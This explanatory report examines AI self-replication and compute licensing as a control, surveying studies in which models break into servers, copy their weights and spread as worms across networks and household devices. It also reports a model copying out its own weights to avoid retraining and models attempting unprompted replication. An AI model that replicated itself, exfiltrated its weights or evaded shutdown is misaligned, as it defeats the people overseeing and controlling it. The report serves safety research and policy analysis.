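# Compute licensing and monitoring as controls on AI replication, and whether they would act too late

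## What AI replication is and why compute became the proposed point of control

Autonomous replication is when an AI system sets up working copies of itself on other machines without human help. A system that spreads this way without the machine owners' permission is a replicator. The closest familiar case is the computer worm, a program that spreads between machines without any action by a user. Most worms are small and run on ordinary computers, but a capable AI system is much larger, and a copy of it can do nothing without hardware powerful enough to run it.

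Replicators depend on hardware, so some proposals for containing them would control compute, the chips and machine time used to train or run AI. Compute licensing would require permission to own, rent or use compute above a set amount. Compute monitoring would record who holds or rents compute and what they use it for.

### What a copy consists of

The core of such a system is a model, which is defined largely by its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. A model often has many billions of weights. They are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Running a trained model is called inference, and it needs much less hardware than training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

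On its own, a language model only produces text. To run commands and pursue a task, it needs a harness, which is software that passes the model's output to the operating system as a command, feeds the result back to the model, and repeats the cycle until the task ends. A prompt, the written instruction that sets the goal, starts the cycle. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a Palisade Research study, therefore treats copying as the transfer of weights, harness and prompts together. The weights of the largest open-weight model in the study's tests, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, take up about 119 gigabytes.

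Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, count a copy of an AI system as a replica only if it is running, has the same functions as the original, and is separate from it. A copy with the same functions can copy itself again, which an ordinary program installed by an AI cannot do. A separate copy keeps running if the original stops. A copied harness that still sends its queries to a hosted model is not separate. Pan and colleagues observe that if OpenAI shut down the server behind its o1 model, the original system and its replica would both stop. The provider of a hosted model therefore has an off switch for every copy that depends on it, but no one has such a switch for a copy that carries its own weights.

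Other writers define the term more broadly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) includes making money to fund operations, acquiring new computing resources, maintaining the copies, and adapting to security measures. Researchers often call this wider ability autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA. Whether AI can "already" replicate depends largely on the definition. Pan and colleagues reported success for 11 of 32 systems, but they had given each one a reachable target machine, and none had to earn the money for it. Acquiring a machine, the step missing from those tests, is the important one for compute controls, because a replicator leaves a customer record if it rents its machines but not if it hijacks them.

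### Capability and propensity

Air and colleagues distinguish capability, which is whether a system can replicate if it tries, from propensity, which is whether it tries. Public discussion tends to conflate the two. An experiment in which researchers instruct a model to replicate measures only capability.

There is less evidence on whether models tend to attempt replication, and the results depend heavily on the set-up. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues on Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model. After further training on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, the model copied out its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, against 0.5 per cent in the control condition. The effect was large, but it was produced by a specific trigger. Air and colleagues also cite a December 2025 report by the UK's AI Security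 Institute, which had seen no spontaneous attempts at replication in its evaluations, although measured capability had risen from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025.

A model's low propensity to replicate offers little reassurance, because a person can instruct it to replicate, and it then needs no motive of its own. The Qwen models in the Palisade tests often refused, but not consistently, and anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safety training by training it further. Controls for open-weight models therefore have to be designed on the assumption that someone will give that instruction. Propensity matters more for a model whose weights stay on a company's servers, where the worry is that the model will leave on its own initiative.

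### From red line to research category

John von Neumann asked in the late 1940s whether a machine could reproduce itself. Pan and colleagues trace the modern concern about self-replication to the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017. These guidelines on AI research, whose endorsers included Stephen Hawking, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, treated self-replication and self-improvement as matters for special caution. Pan and colleagues report that later international statements on AI safety commonly included self-replication in a short list of red lines that AI systems should not cross. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris says in its forum post *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* that it called for the same red line in an op-ed with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

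Grey and Segerie argue that replication is a particular concern because the usual means of control, such as monitoring the queries that reach a model or shutting down its servers, stop working once copies run elsewhere. They also argue that copies that evade detection or earn money more efficiently will outlast the others, so the population will shift over time towards survival and spread, whatever its makers intended. This evolutionary argument assumes that copies vary and persist for a good while, which is a much stronger assumption than that a single copy succeeds.

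The AI companies addressed the concern in their safety policies, then gradually dropped it. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, took effect in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). Replication was one of the abilities that would trigger stronger safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the second version, replaced that trigger with a "checkpoint", which a model would reach by performing, unaided, a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours. Anthropic regarded such tasks as possible precursors to full replication or to automated AI research. Reaching the checkpoint would prompt further evaluation and faster preparation of safeguards, but would no longer automatically require ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), a standard that includes strong protection against theft of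 the weights by non-state attackers. According to the changelog, Anthropic had chosen replication as a trigger to have some threshold while it learned more about the threats, and had since concluded that the ability, "at the levels we initially considered", did not call for ASL-3.

That position is defensible, because copying oneself in a simple test is much easier than surviving on the internet against people who want the copies gone. But Anthropic did not say which level would call for stronger safeguards. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical commentary, objected that the new policy mentioned self-exfiltration, in which a model copies out its own weights, only in parentheses. It also complained that a policy once about containment had become one about security alone. The criticism is slightly overstated, since an appendix does describe systems that earn revenue and run copies of themselves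 in "hard-to-shut-down operations", but the policy doesn't tie any required safeguard to that description.

The checkpoint was also removed. Air and colleagues date this to version 3.0, of February 2026, and the later text supports this. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), released in July, has four thresholds: help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development. Replication appears only in the changelog entry for 2024. The threshold for misaligned AI comes closest to covering it, but in the near term that threshold is mainly about an AI inside a major AI company interfering with the training of its successors, which is a different problem from copies on strangers' machines.

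Anthropic published no reason specific to replication for this last step. In the announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite as a whole: fixed capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than the company expected, governments had moved slowly, and a company might find it impossible to put the safeguards for higher levels in place alone.

OpenAI made a similar change. According to Pan and colleagues, its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart of Anthropic's policy, had listed self-replication with minimal human instruction as a critical risk. Air and colleagues report that the second version, released in 2025, moved replication from a tracked category to a research category, so it can no longer block a release. They do not give OpenAI's reason.

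Both companies' changes concern what a developer requires of itself before it releases its own models. The changes matter more since May 2026, when the Palisade group published tests in which open-weight models carried out the whole replication process against deliberately weak targets. Safeguards against replicators now have to come largely from outside these policies, and compute is the candidate that people outside the companies can most easily control.

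### The case for compute, and its difficulty

A weights file is hard to control. At one gigabit per second, a 119-gigabyte file can be copied across a network in about sixteen minutes, and the sender keeps the original. Once a model is published, nobody can count the copies or recall them.

Chips are different in almost every respect that matters to a regulator. Each one sits in one place at a time and draws power there. Only a handful of firms can make the advanced kinds, so a government that wants to know who holds large quantities can start with a short list of sellers. Hardware also puts a ceiling on the number of copies that can run at once: if each copy needs two chips, a replicator with a thousand chips can run at most five hundred. (The ceiling does not apply to dormant copies. Weights on a disk need no AI chip at all until someone, or something, starts them again.)

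Training a leading model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, which makes it easy to notice, and a training licence applies before the dangerous model exists. Replication happens afterwards and needs only inference. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B runs on two Nvidia H100 chips, which Air and colleagues price at $5 to $8 an hour from cloud providers. Two smaller Qwen models that also replicated in their tests need a single A100, an older Nvidia chip, at $1 to $2 an hour. A licensing threshold high enough to single out big training runs would miss machines of this size, while one low enough to catch them would also catch university groups, small companies and some hobbyists. Licences for future training also have no effect on weights that are already public.

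Training controls could still limit which models come into existence. The most capable models may also need specialised infrastructure and far more hardware per copy, which would leave fewer places where they could run copies of themselves. Air and colleagues count this as an extra barrier for a rogue frontier system, but expect it to fall as small models improve and developers find cheaper ways to run large ones. The case for compute as a control on replication is therefore strongest for very large models with closely held weights and weakest for small open-weight ones.

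### Five points at which a control could act

Before training begins, a licensing authority could refuse permission for a large run or attach conditions to it. This is the only stage at which a control can prevent the model from being created. It is also when the least is known about the model, because nobody can test a model's ability to replicate until it exists.

Before release, a developer or an outside evaluator can test the finished model and decide who may have it. For an open-weight model, this is the last time any single party can make that decision. For a hosted model, the developer can change the decision later, provided the weights are still under its control. Thieves might take the weights, or the model might copy them out during internal use, so security has to be in place before release.

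A replicating AI needs a machine for every running copy, and it can rent one, buy one, hijack one, or find a person willing to supply it. Know-your-customer checks, which require providers to verify the identity of those who rent their machines, apply to renting. They do little about hijacking, because the AI takes over a machine whose lawful customer has already passed the check.

While copies are spreading, control depends on detection and response. Someone has to notice the traffic or the unexpected load on the chips, work out what it is, and isolate the machines before the next copies start. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes in the Palisade tests, so even a perfectly accurate control can fail at this stage if it is too slow.

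Once copies have spread, there is no longer one place to act, and stopping them means disabling every copy. *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* gives the bleakest assessment of this stage. The post argues that once a capable model with public weights can cover its own costs and hide, even rebooting all the large cloud providers would not be enough, because individuals could download and relaunch the model, and a single surviving copy could restart the spread. Its conclusion is less certain for early replicators with little ability to adapt, which it predicts will be "very dumb" and could perhaps be stopped if they cause enough disruption for society to make the effort.

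## What a replicating AI needs, and what experiments have shown

A single surviving copy can start spreading again only if it can find a suitable machine, gain access to it and start a working model there without help. Since 2024, researchers have tested AI systems on these steps, first with most of the obstacles removed and more recently with some restored.

### The stages of replication

A replicating AI first has to reach another machine over a network and gain the ability to run code there, either by renting the machine or by breaking into it. It then transfers the weights, the harness and the prompt, starts inference, and checks that the new copy responds. If the new copy looks for another machine to copy itself to, the process repeats.

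A failure at any stage ends the attempt, so the chance of a complete copy is the product of the chances at each stage. An AI that completes each of four stages 80 per cent of the time will complete all four only 41 per cent of the time. High scores on single stages are therefore weak evidence that a system can replicate.

Breaking in takes skill in computer security. The later stages are closer to ordinary system administration, such as checking disk space, moving large files and installing software that matches the hardware, but they have caused more trouble than one might expect. In the Palisade tests of May 2026, Air and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-122B-A10B gained full control of its target in 64 per cent of the runs it did not refuse, but located the model files it was supposed to copy in only 26 per cent. They attributed most of the late failures to transfers that timed out and sessions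 that exceeded the amount of text the model can handle at once. A better harness could prevent many of these failures without any improvement in the model.

### How much memory a copy needs

The machine also needs enough memory to hold the model. A model's size in memory is its number of parameters, or weights, multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. Developers commonly store a parameter in 16 bits (two bytes), so a model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 54 GB. Quantisation rounds the parameters so that they take up fewer bits. At 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter, the same model takes up 13.5 GB, but it loses some accuracy.

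The difference determines which machines can host a copy. Most large models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), and a 54 GB model needs a data-centre GPU such as an A100 with 80 GB of memory. A 13.5 GB model fits on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 GB. Both also need memory for the text they are processing, and a long replication session uses more of it than a short chat.

Qwen3.5-122B-A10B took up 119 GB in the Palisade tests, or roughly one byte per parameter, so it fit on two 80 GB chips. At 16 bits per parameter, it would have taken up 244 GB and needed at least four chips. The "A10B" in its name means that it uses only about 10 billion of its 122 billion parameters for any one piece of text. That makes it faster, but all 122 billion still have to be in memory.

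Several small machines can run one model together if each holds part of it. They must exchange data over the network for every piece of text they produce, which is slow, as Anthropic's experiment with TV boxes (described below) showed.

Size also affects transfer time. At one gigabit per second, 54 GB takes about seven minutes to send and 13.5 GB takes less than two. A home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second takes an hour and a half to send the smaller file. A replicator with public weights can sometimes skip this step, because the new host can download the model directly. In a minority of the Palisade runs, most often with Claude Opus 4.6, the agent worked out unprompted that the model was available on Hugging Face, a public repository, and downloaded it from there.

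Few machines on the internet meet these requirements today. Air and colleagues did not test whether an AI could find reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs, but they think this step is probably the main bottleneck for replication outside the laboratory.

### Carrying the weights or calling a hosted model

An agent can also spread without moving any weights. It copies its harness, instructions and notes to a new machine, and the copy sends its queries to a model on a company's servers. *Personality self-replicators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes this from replication by copying weights. It considers copying weights hard for current models, partly because the files are so large and partly because some AI companies have begun to guard against their removal. Copying the harness avoids both problems, and the copy can run on almost any computer.

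The drawback of calling a hosted model is that the agent depends on the provider, which can close an account and so disable every copy that uses it. The provider might have to do this repeatedly, because the agent may have other accounts or keys stolen from other people. An agent that calls an open-weight model depends less on any one provider, since many companies can host the same model and a copy cut off by one can switch to another. An agent that relies on a closed model has far fewer providers to choose from.

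A replicating AI can also run its model on some machines and query it from others, which matters a good deal for compute controls. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that puts a full copy of its model only on hijacked machines with a GPU. Machines without one, such as cheap connected devices, receive the harness and send their queries to the GPU hosts. If a GPU host goes offline, the queries go to another. Because the worm hosts the model itself, no lawful provider can cut these light copies off. The worm can therefore occupy far more machines than it has GPUs.

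An AI's character could also move to another model without its weights. *Persona self-replication experiment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports on a persona that had emerged in conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The experimenters gave it a more capable model as a helper (Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5) and access to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. The persona then directed its own re-creation on a standard GPT-4o and, less faithfully, on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. OpenAI can withdraw the GPT-4o version but not the Llama version, because Llama is an open-weight model. Such a copy may preserve more or less of the original persona, but it clearly falls short of Pan and colleagues' strict definition of a replica.

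### Tests that supplied the target machine

The first widely reported experiment came from Fudan University in December 2024. According to Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself*, the researchers gave two open-weight models, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a harness and an instruction to replicate. Over ten trials, the Llama model produced a separate, working copy 50 per cent of the time and the Qwen model 90 per cent. The study also covered two more elaborate scenarios, one in which the model was to notice that a shutdown was coming and copy itself first, and another in which it was to set up a copy that would make further copies.

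Ten trials are too few to rank the two models. When they met obstacles such as missing files or conflicting software, the models often killed the conflicting processes, restarted the system to clear a hardware error or searched the machine for useful information, all without help. But they did not have to outwit anyone or acquire a machine. The task consisted largely of writing code and operating a command line, which language models already did well.

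The second Fudan study, by Pan and colleagues, raised the number of systems to 32 and found that much smaller models could also succeed. Air and colleagues cite a 70 per cent success rate for one with 32 billion parameters, again with direct access to the target. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark in which models work at a command line in a controlled environment, grades replication by difficulty, because copying a file on one machine is much easier than setting up a copy on a neighbouring one. Eight leading models succeeded in 26 of 40 pairings of model and task (65 per cent). The models differed more in efficiency than in ability.

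The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) instead broke replication into parts. Its benchmark, RepliBench, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, has 86 tasks in 20 families. They cover four domains: obtaining resources, getting the weights out, setting up a copy on new compute, and keeping access to that compute for a long time. The first two domains include steps that the Fudan tests left out, such as dealing with companies that rent out machines.

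Air and colleagues report that in 2025 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families. The scoring was generous, since a model got ten attempts at each task and needed to succeed only once. Models were consistently good at obtaining compute, such as by navigating a provider's website and tools, but worse at setting up copies and holding on to the machines. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving fast. AISI also cautions that success on every component would not guarantee success on the whole, as the multiplication above shows.

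Renting a machine is the stage at which a know-your-customer check could stop a replicator, but it was the easiest stage for models in RepliBench.

### Tests in which the AI had to break in

Air and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to test intrusion and replication together. Each run used two isolated containers on a GPU server. One held the agent and the weights, and the other held a web application with one planted flaw. The prompt named the target and told the agent to break in and install a working copy there. A run succeeded if the installed model answered requests.

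The open-weight models copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models have no access to theirs, so they copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The Claude and GPT scores measure how well a leading model can break into a machine and install another model on it. Air and colleagues treat these scores as an estimate of what future open-weight models will be able to do.

| Model | Runs without a refusal | Working copy, refusals excluded | Working copy, all runs |
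|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 of 124 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 of 26 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 of 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 of 59 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 of 40 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 47 of 50 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 36 of 82 | 33% | 15% |

Excluding refusals makes sense for the Qwen models, because anyone who holds their weights can train the refusals away. It makes less sense for GPT-5.4, which refused more than half the time and whose users cannot retrain it so freely. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B both scored 33 per cent, but these scores should be compared cautiously because the Qwen model handed the copying to a second agent that started fresh, while GPT-5.4 did everything in one session and with a different harness. The samples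 are also small. The Qwen result, based on 48 runs, is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 22 and 47 per cent.

The improvement between generations is too large to dismiss over minor objections. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes Casanova-Mazet, an outside commentator who considers this trend the study's most important result.

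Air and colleagues then tested whether a copy could make copies. They took copies that Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had successfully set up and released them against new targets with different flaws. The success rate was 9 per cent at the second hop and 6 per cent at the third. Combined with the 19 per cent rate for the first hop, this gives a single line of copies about one chance in a thousand of getting through all three if each copy has one try, though a real replicator could try again.

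In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B completed a full chain of replication. It started with one prompt on a rented machine in Canada and copied its weights, harness and prompt to machines in the United States, Finland and India in turn, exploiting a different flaw each time. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human intervention. The demonstration doesn't provide a success rate, and the researchers had set up each machine so that the next target could always be reached under the same name.

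A month later, in June 2026, Guan and colleagues described a worm that worked without that last convenience. Their agent started on one machine inside a simulated company network with no knowledge of its layout. It had to discover the 33 hosts, work out the weakness of each and choose an attack. The hosts included Linux and Windows systems and simulated connected devices, and their flaws came from catalogues of those that attackers exploit in practice. The agent devised its attacks as it went along, unlike a conventional worm, which carries a fixed set and can be stopped by patching a few flaws.

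It used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single A100. Guan and colleagues argue that models of this size reason well enough to attack a network but lack detailed knowledge, which a harness can supply. Their harness gave the model guidance for each situation, stored its findings and made it abandon attacks that kept failing.

Over 15 runs of seven days each, the worm gained administrator rights on an average of 23.1 hosts and set up copies on 20.4, or 61.8 per cent of the network. Only 44 per cent of exploitation attempts succeeded. Most failures came from errors in the attack code, such as a misplaced quotation mark, rather than errors of strategy. The worm spread despite these failures because every new copy could retry the hosts that other copies had failed to exploit.

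Three more hosts had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training. Given the published advisories, the agent gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. A replicator that can use new advisories this way doesn't run out of attacks when defenders patch older flaws.

However, the headline figure measures the spread of the harness. Guan and colleagues had 30 GPUs in total, so in the main runs all copies used a shared pool that the researchers provided, and none had to set up its own model. In a separate test with real GPUs, the worm completed that step in 68.8 per cent of 32 attempts. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the pool may have made the spread look faster than it would be for an attacker who starts with a single GPU.

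### Anthropic's tests on household devices

Both of those studies assume that the replicator can find GPUs. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a study of whether a replicator could do without data centres. The team considered cheap connected home devices, which tend to have poor security, as possible hosts. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* explains that the study tested parts of such a replicator separately, not the whole.

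Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, managed to start inference on eight of nine kinds of unfamiliar machine, including Apple computers, a Google AI chip and a gaming PC, whereas conventional malware needs a version written for each platform. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that when each instance of the model left notes for the next, the success rate rose from 45 per cent to 84 per cent by the fifth generation. Copies could in this way pass on improvements without changes to their weights, which makes the evolutionary argument for concern about replication somewhat more concrete.

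The researchers also looked at computing power. They linked 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, at about $55 each, and used them to run Gemma4-26B-A4B, a model with 26 billion parameters. It produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, so a thousand tokens, less than two pages of text, would take about 43 minutes. From the speeds they measured, the researchers estimate that Qwen3.5-9B would need 28 to 51 hours to set up inference on a new host, and Gemma would need 71 to 150 hours.

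They also estimated what a very large botnet could do at this rate. Kimwolf, a real botnet, had infected more than two million devices at its peak. Divided into groups of 15, that many devices could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma. Together, the copies would produce about 52,000 tokens per second, which Anthropic equates to the output of about 40 H100 chips, the number in five ordinary eight-chip data-centre servers. The actual output would probably be lower, because the 15 boxes were on one local network, and boxes scattered across the internet would exchange data more slowly.

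The last part tested the spread itself on eight rented cloud machines that imitated Android devices, each with a debugging interface left open without a password. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, got through all eight in four of five trials and through seven in the other. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it.

But GLM-5.2 did not copy itself. It takes up more than a terabyte and ran on a separate server throughout, installing Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller and older model, on each device. Tom's Hardware points out that the models able to carry out the sequence are too large for the devices, while those that fit cannot do it reliably. NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* quotes the Anthropic researchers as writing that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator". They also did not demonstrate replication through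 commercial data centres, as The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) notes, although they expect future systems to target data-centre chips.

### Disputes over realism

Security specialists have mostly accepted these results but questioned how far they apply to real networks. Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive security, agreed that the Palisade study was probably the first in which an AI model broke into a server to copy itself there. But Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports that he considered many of the test environments "like soft jelly", with flaws planted for the models to find. He expected much less frightening results in a company network with even moderate monitoring.

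Air and colleagues concede most of this. Their targets had no firewall, no limit on repeated requests and no software to detect intruders. Each application also stored login details for the underlying machine, which real ones rarely do, so an attacker would normally need several more steps. They reply that their contribution concerns what follows a break-in, and that AI models are getting better at hacking anyway. That is a fair defence of their findings on what follows a break-in, but the overall success rate in a real network remains unknown, and neither 33 nor 81 per cent is an estimate of it.

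O'Reilly's other objection is that sending 100 GB through a company network for every new host would make so much noise that defenders would almost certainly catch the intruder. This objection is strong for an office network but weaker for the places where an AI that copies its own weights has to go. As Air and colleagues point out, machines with large GPUs often belong to people who routinely move large models. The objection also weakens as capable models get smaller. A capable model with 27 billion parameters at 4 bits is about a ninth the size of the one that needed 119 GB.

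The absence of defenders is a more serious limitation in the study by Guan and colleagues, because its most notable result is how far the worm spread. Every host in the network had at least one exploitable flaw, and none ran antivirus or other active protection. A real network would have a few weak machines among many sound ones. Guan and colleagues answer that these conditions limit what the results imply about the maturity of this particular worm, but not about the kind of threat. They also deliberately left out concealment, so a criminal's version would be harder to find. Still, it is an important open question whether a worm whose attacks fail more often than they succeed could last a week among alert defenders, because failed attacks leave traces.

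Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that running a small model on cheap TVs did not amount to a security crisis and that Anthropic's post contained "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). The details support him on the immediate danger. An interface without a password presents no obstacle, and Tom's Hardware adds that the traffic between the parts of a divided model would be very easy to detect. Other specialists quoted by Geo News took the work more seriously. Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver was troubled by the idea of a worm that can improvise ways to take over devices. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the scenario reasonable to consider, given incidents in the preceding months in which AI systems had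 exceeded their limits, but warned against treating it as a prediction.

Another complaint is that researchers told the models to replicate, so the tests measured capability, not propensity. Air and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate without being asked to when they had access to a cluster of machines and were under operational pressure. Those models already had the access they needed, so the study did not test whether a model would break into a stranger's machine to replicate.

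### The forecast for the end of 2026

Anthropic projects that models with about 30 billion parameters could reach the level needed for autonomous replication by the end of 2026. The projection extrapolates from past growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one measure of general ability. It is too early to tell whether the projection is right. On 31 October, Bonifacic (2026) still described self-replication as a future event in *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, and considered the threat less novel than it seems.

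Whether Anthropic's forecast is judged correct will depend on the test used. In the Palisade study in May, a model with 27 billion parameters copied itself from machine to machine, with a harness that divided the work and a data-centre GPU at every stop. If that counts, the forecast had already come true when Anthropic made it. If the forecast means a small model that spreads reliably across household devices on its own, greater general ability is only part of what is needed. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 15 GB even at 4 bits, and the TV boxes in Anthropic's experiment had 4 GB each. A copy would have to be split across at least four of them, and would still run only as fast as a TV box allows.

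## Licensing large-scale computing

Licensing proposals start with the clusters of thousands of chips on which companies train their leading models, which are far larger than the single data-centre chips and household devices in those experiments. Licensing makes an activity unlawful without an authority's permission, so it is a stronger control than a duty to register, publish a safety plan or report accidents. Neither the EU nor the United States has a general licensing requirement for training or releasing AI models.

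### What the authority counts

Training a model takes many simple arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations. Most proposals and laws set their thresholds by the total number of these operations, because it is a rough guide to a model's cost and ability. A common rule of thumb estimates the total as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens of training text. A model with 27 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens therefore takes about 5 × 10^24 operations.

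A limit on operations per second applies to running hardware, so it can cover inference as well as training. Counting chips is cruder, but an inspector can do it by walking through a building. Because chips differ in speed, some proposals convert them into a common unit. Article II of the draft treaty that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defines one H100-equivalent as 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision.

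A limit on chips also limits what an unlicensed owner can train in a reasonable time. According to *Article V* from If Anyone Builds It, 16 H100s running at 8-bit precision and half their top speed would perform 10^22 operations in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years.

Training totals are hard to audit when one model learns from another. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, would include the training of every earlier model that a new model builds on. Under the accounting rules in *Keep the Future Human*'s *Appendixes*, a large model's training total counts toward the total of any small model that learned from its output. This rule matters a good deal for replication because small models fit on ordinary machines. If the authority counted only a small model's own training, a developer could give it much of a licensed model's ability without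 applying for a license for the small model.

### Permission, conditions and refusal

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes licences for three stages: assembling the hardware, training the model and deploying it. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a licence for its data centres, and its partner OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. A regulator could instead issue a single licence at the start, with duties that last for the model's life. Smith warns against regulating deployment alone, because thieves could take a model from a poorly secured cluster during training.

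Smith suggests requiring licensees to secure their facilities and hardware, limit who can access the model weights, and run programmes against insider threats. Developers would also have to test for dangerous abilities during training, before release and afterwards. Smith lists autonomous replication among the dangers that might be discovered only after deployment, and would require licensees to monitor for them. He concedes that the science of evaluation was at an early stage. This is a serious weakness in a licensing scheme, because an authority that cannot tell which models are dangerous has little basis for refusing a licence.

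Smith finds no obvious place in the US government for the licensing body. The Commerce Department knows the chip trade through export controls, while the Energy Department has the national laboratories and long experience with supercomputers and nuclear secrets. Congress could also create a new agency. The licensing body would need technical staff and, perhaps most importantly, the ability to act quickly.

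Article IV of the draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* would require governments to report any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations to a new international agency before the run began. The report would include the training code and an estimate of the total operations, and the agency's staff would get supervised access to the data. If the agency did not reply within 30 days, the run could go ahead, although the agency could extend its review as often as it liked. It could refuse a run for lack of access to the data, demand copies of the partly trained model, and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. Runs above 10^24 operations would be banned unless the agency's executive council granted an exception by a two-thirds vote.

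The proposals also differ on what a refusal would mean. Under Smith's scheme, a developer that went ahead anyway would be breaking the law, like any other unlicensed business. Aguirre wants the hardware to enforce the decision. Large clusters would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to continue computing, so a refusal would stop the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes responding to states that defy the rules with diplomacy and economic sanctions first and, if those failed, letting members disrupt the work by other means.

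### How low the proposed limits go

Aguirre would ban training above 10^27 operations and inference above 10^20 operations per second until an international agreement lifted the cap. Developers would have to register training runs above 10^25 operations. Below the cap, requirements would also depend on a system's abilities. A system strong in all three of autonomy, generality and intelligence would need a national authority's approval before training. A system strong in any two would need to be registered before training, and would need an approved safety case and independent audits before deployment.

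These ability tiers are more relevant to replication than his caps because they apply to models of any size. A small model that can carry out long tasks unsupervised across many subjects would count as strong in autonomy and generality however little compute it used. But someone has to test the model and classify it correctly, whereas applying a compute threshold requires only arithmetic.

Yudkowsky and Soares would set a far lower limit. In *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, from If Anyone Builds It, they propose making it illegal for individuals to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s. They argue that a limit that is too low hampers a few people with interesting projects (nine H100s cost at least $270,000), while one that is too high could lead to human extinction.

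The treaty doubles the allowance to 16 H100-equivalents, partly for practical reasons. *Article V* says intelligence services can probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents, might locate those with 1,000, and would struggle to locate those with fewer than 100. Few hobbyists own 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, use the same chip limit and the same two training thresholds. Their ban would cover models well short of today's leaders, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which they estimate took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations to train, respectively.

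The designers of all these limits meant to restrict the creation of superintelligence, an AI much more capable than humans at every mental task. They did not set the limits with an existing small model in mind.

### What the law required in late 2026

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. The act's explanatory preamble includes self-replication among the risks to consider. The Commission can require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, but providers do not need its approval to train or release one.

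California, New York and Illinois set their regulatory threshold at 10^26 operations. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceeded it in 2026, and that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. California requires developers of models above the threshold to disclose information about them and report critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks.

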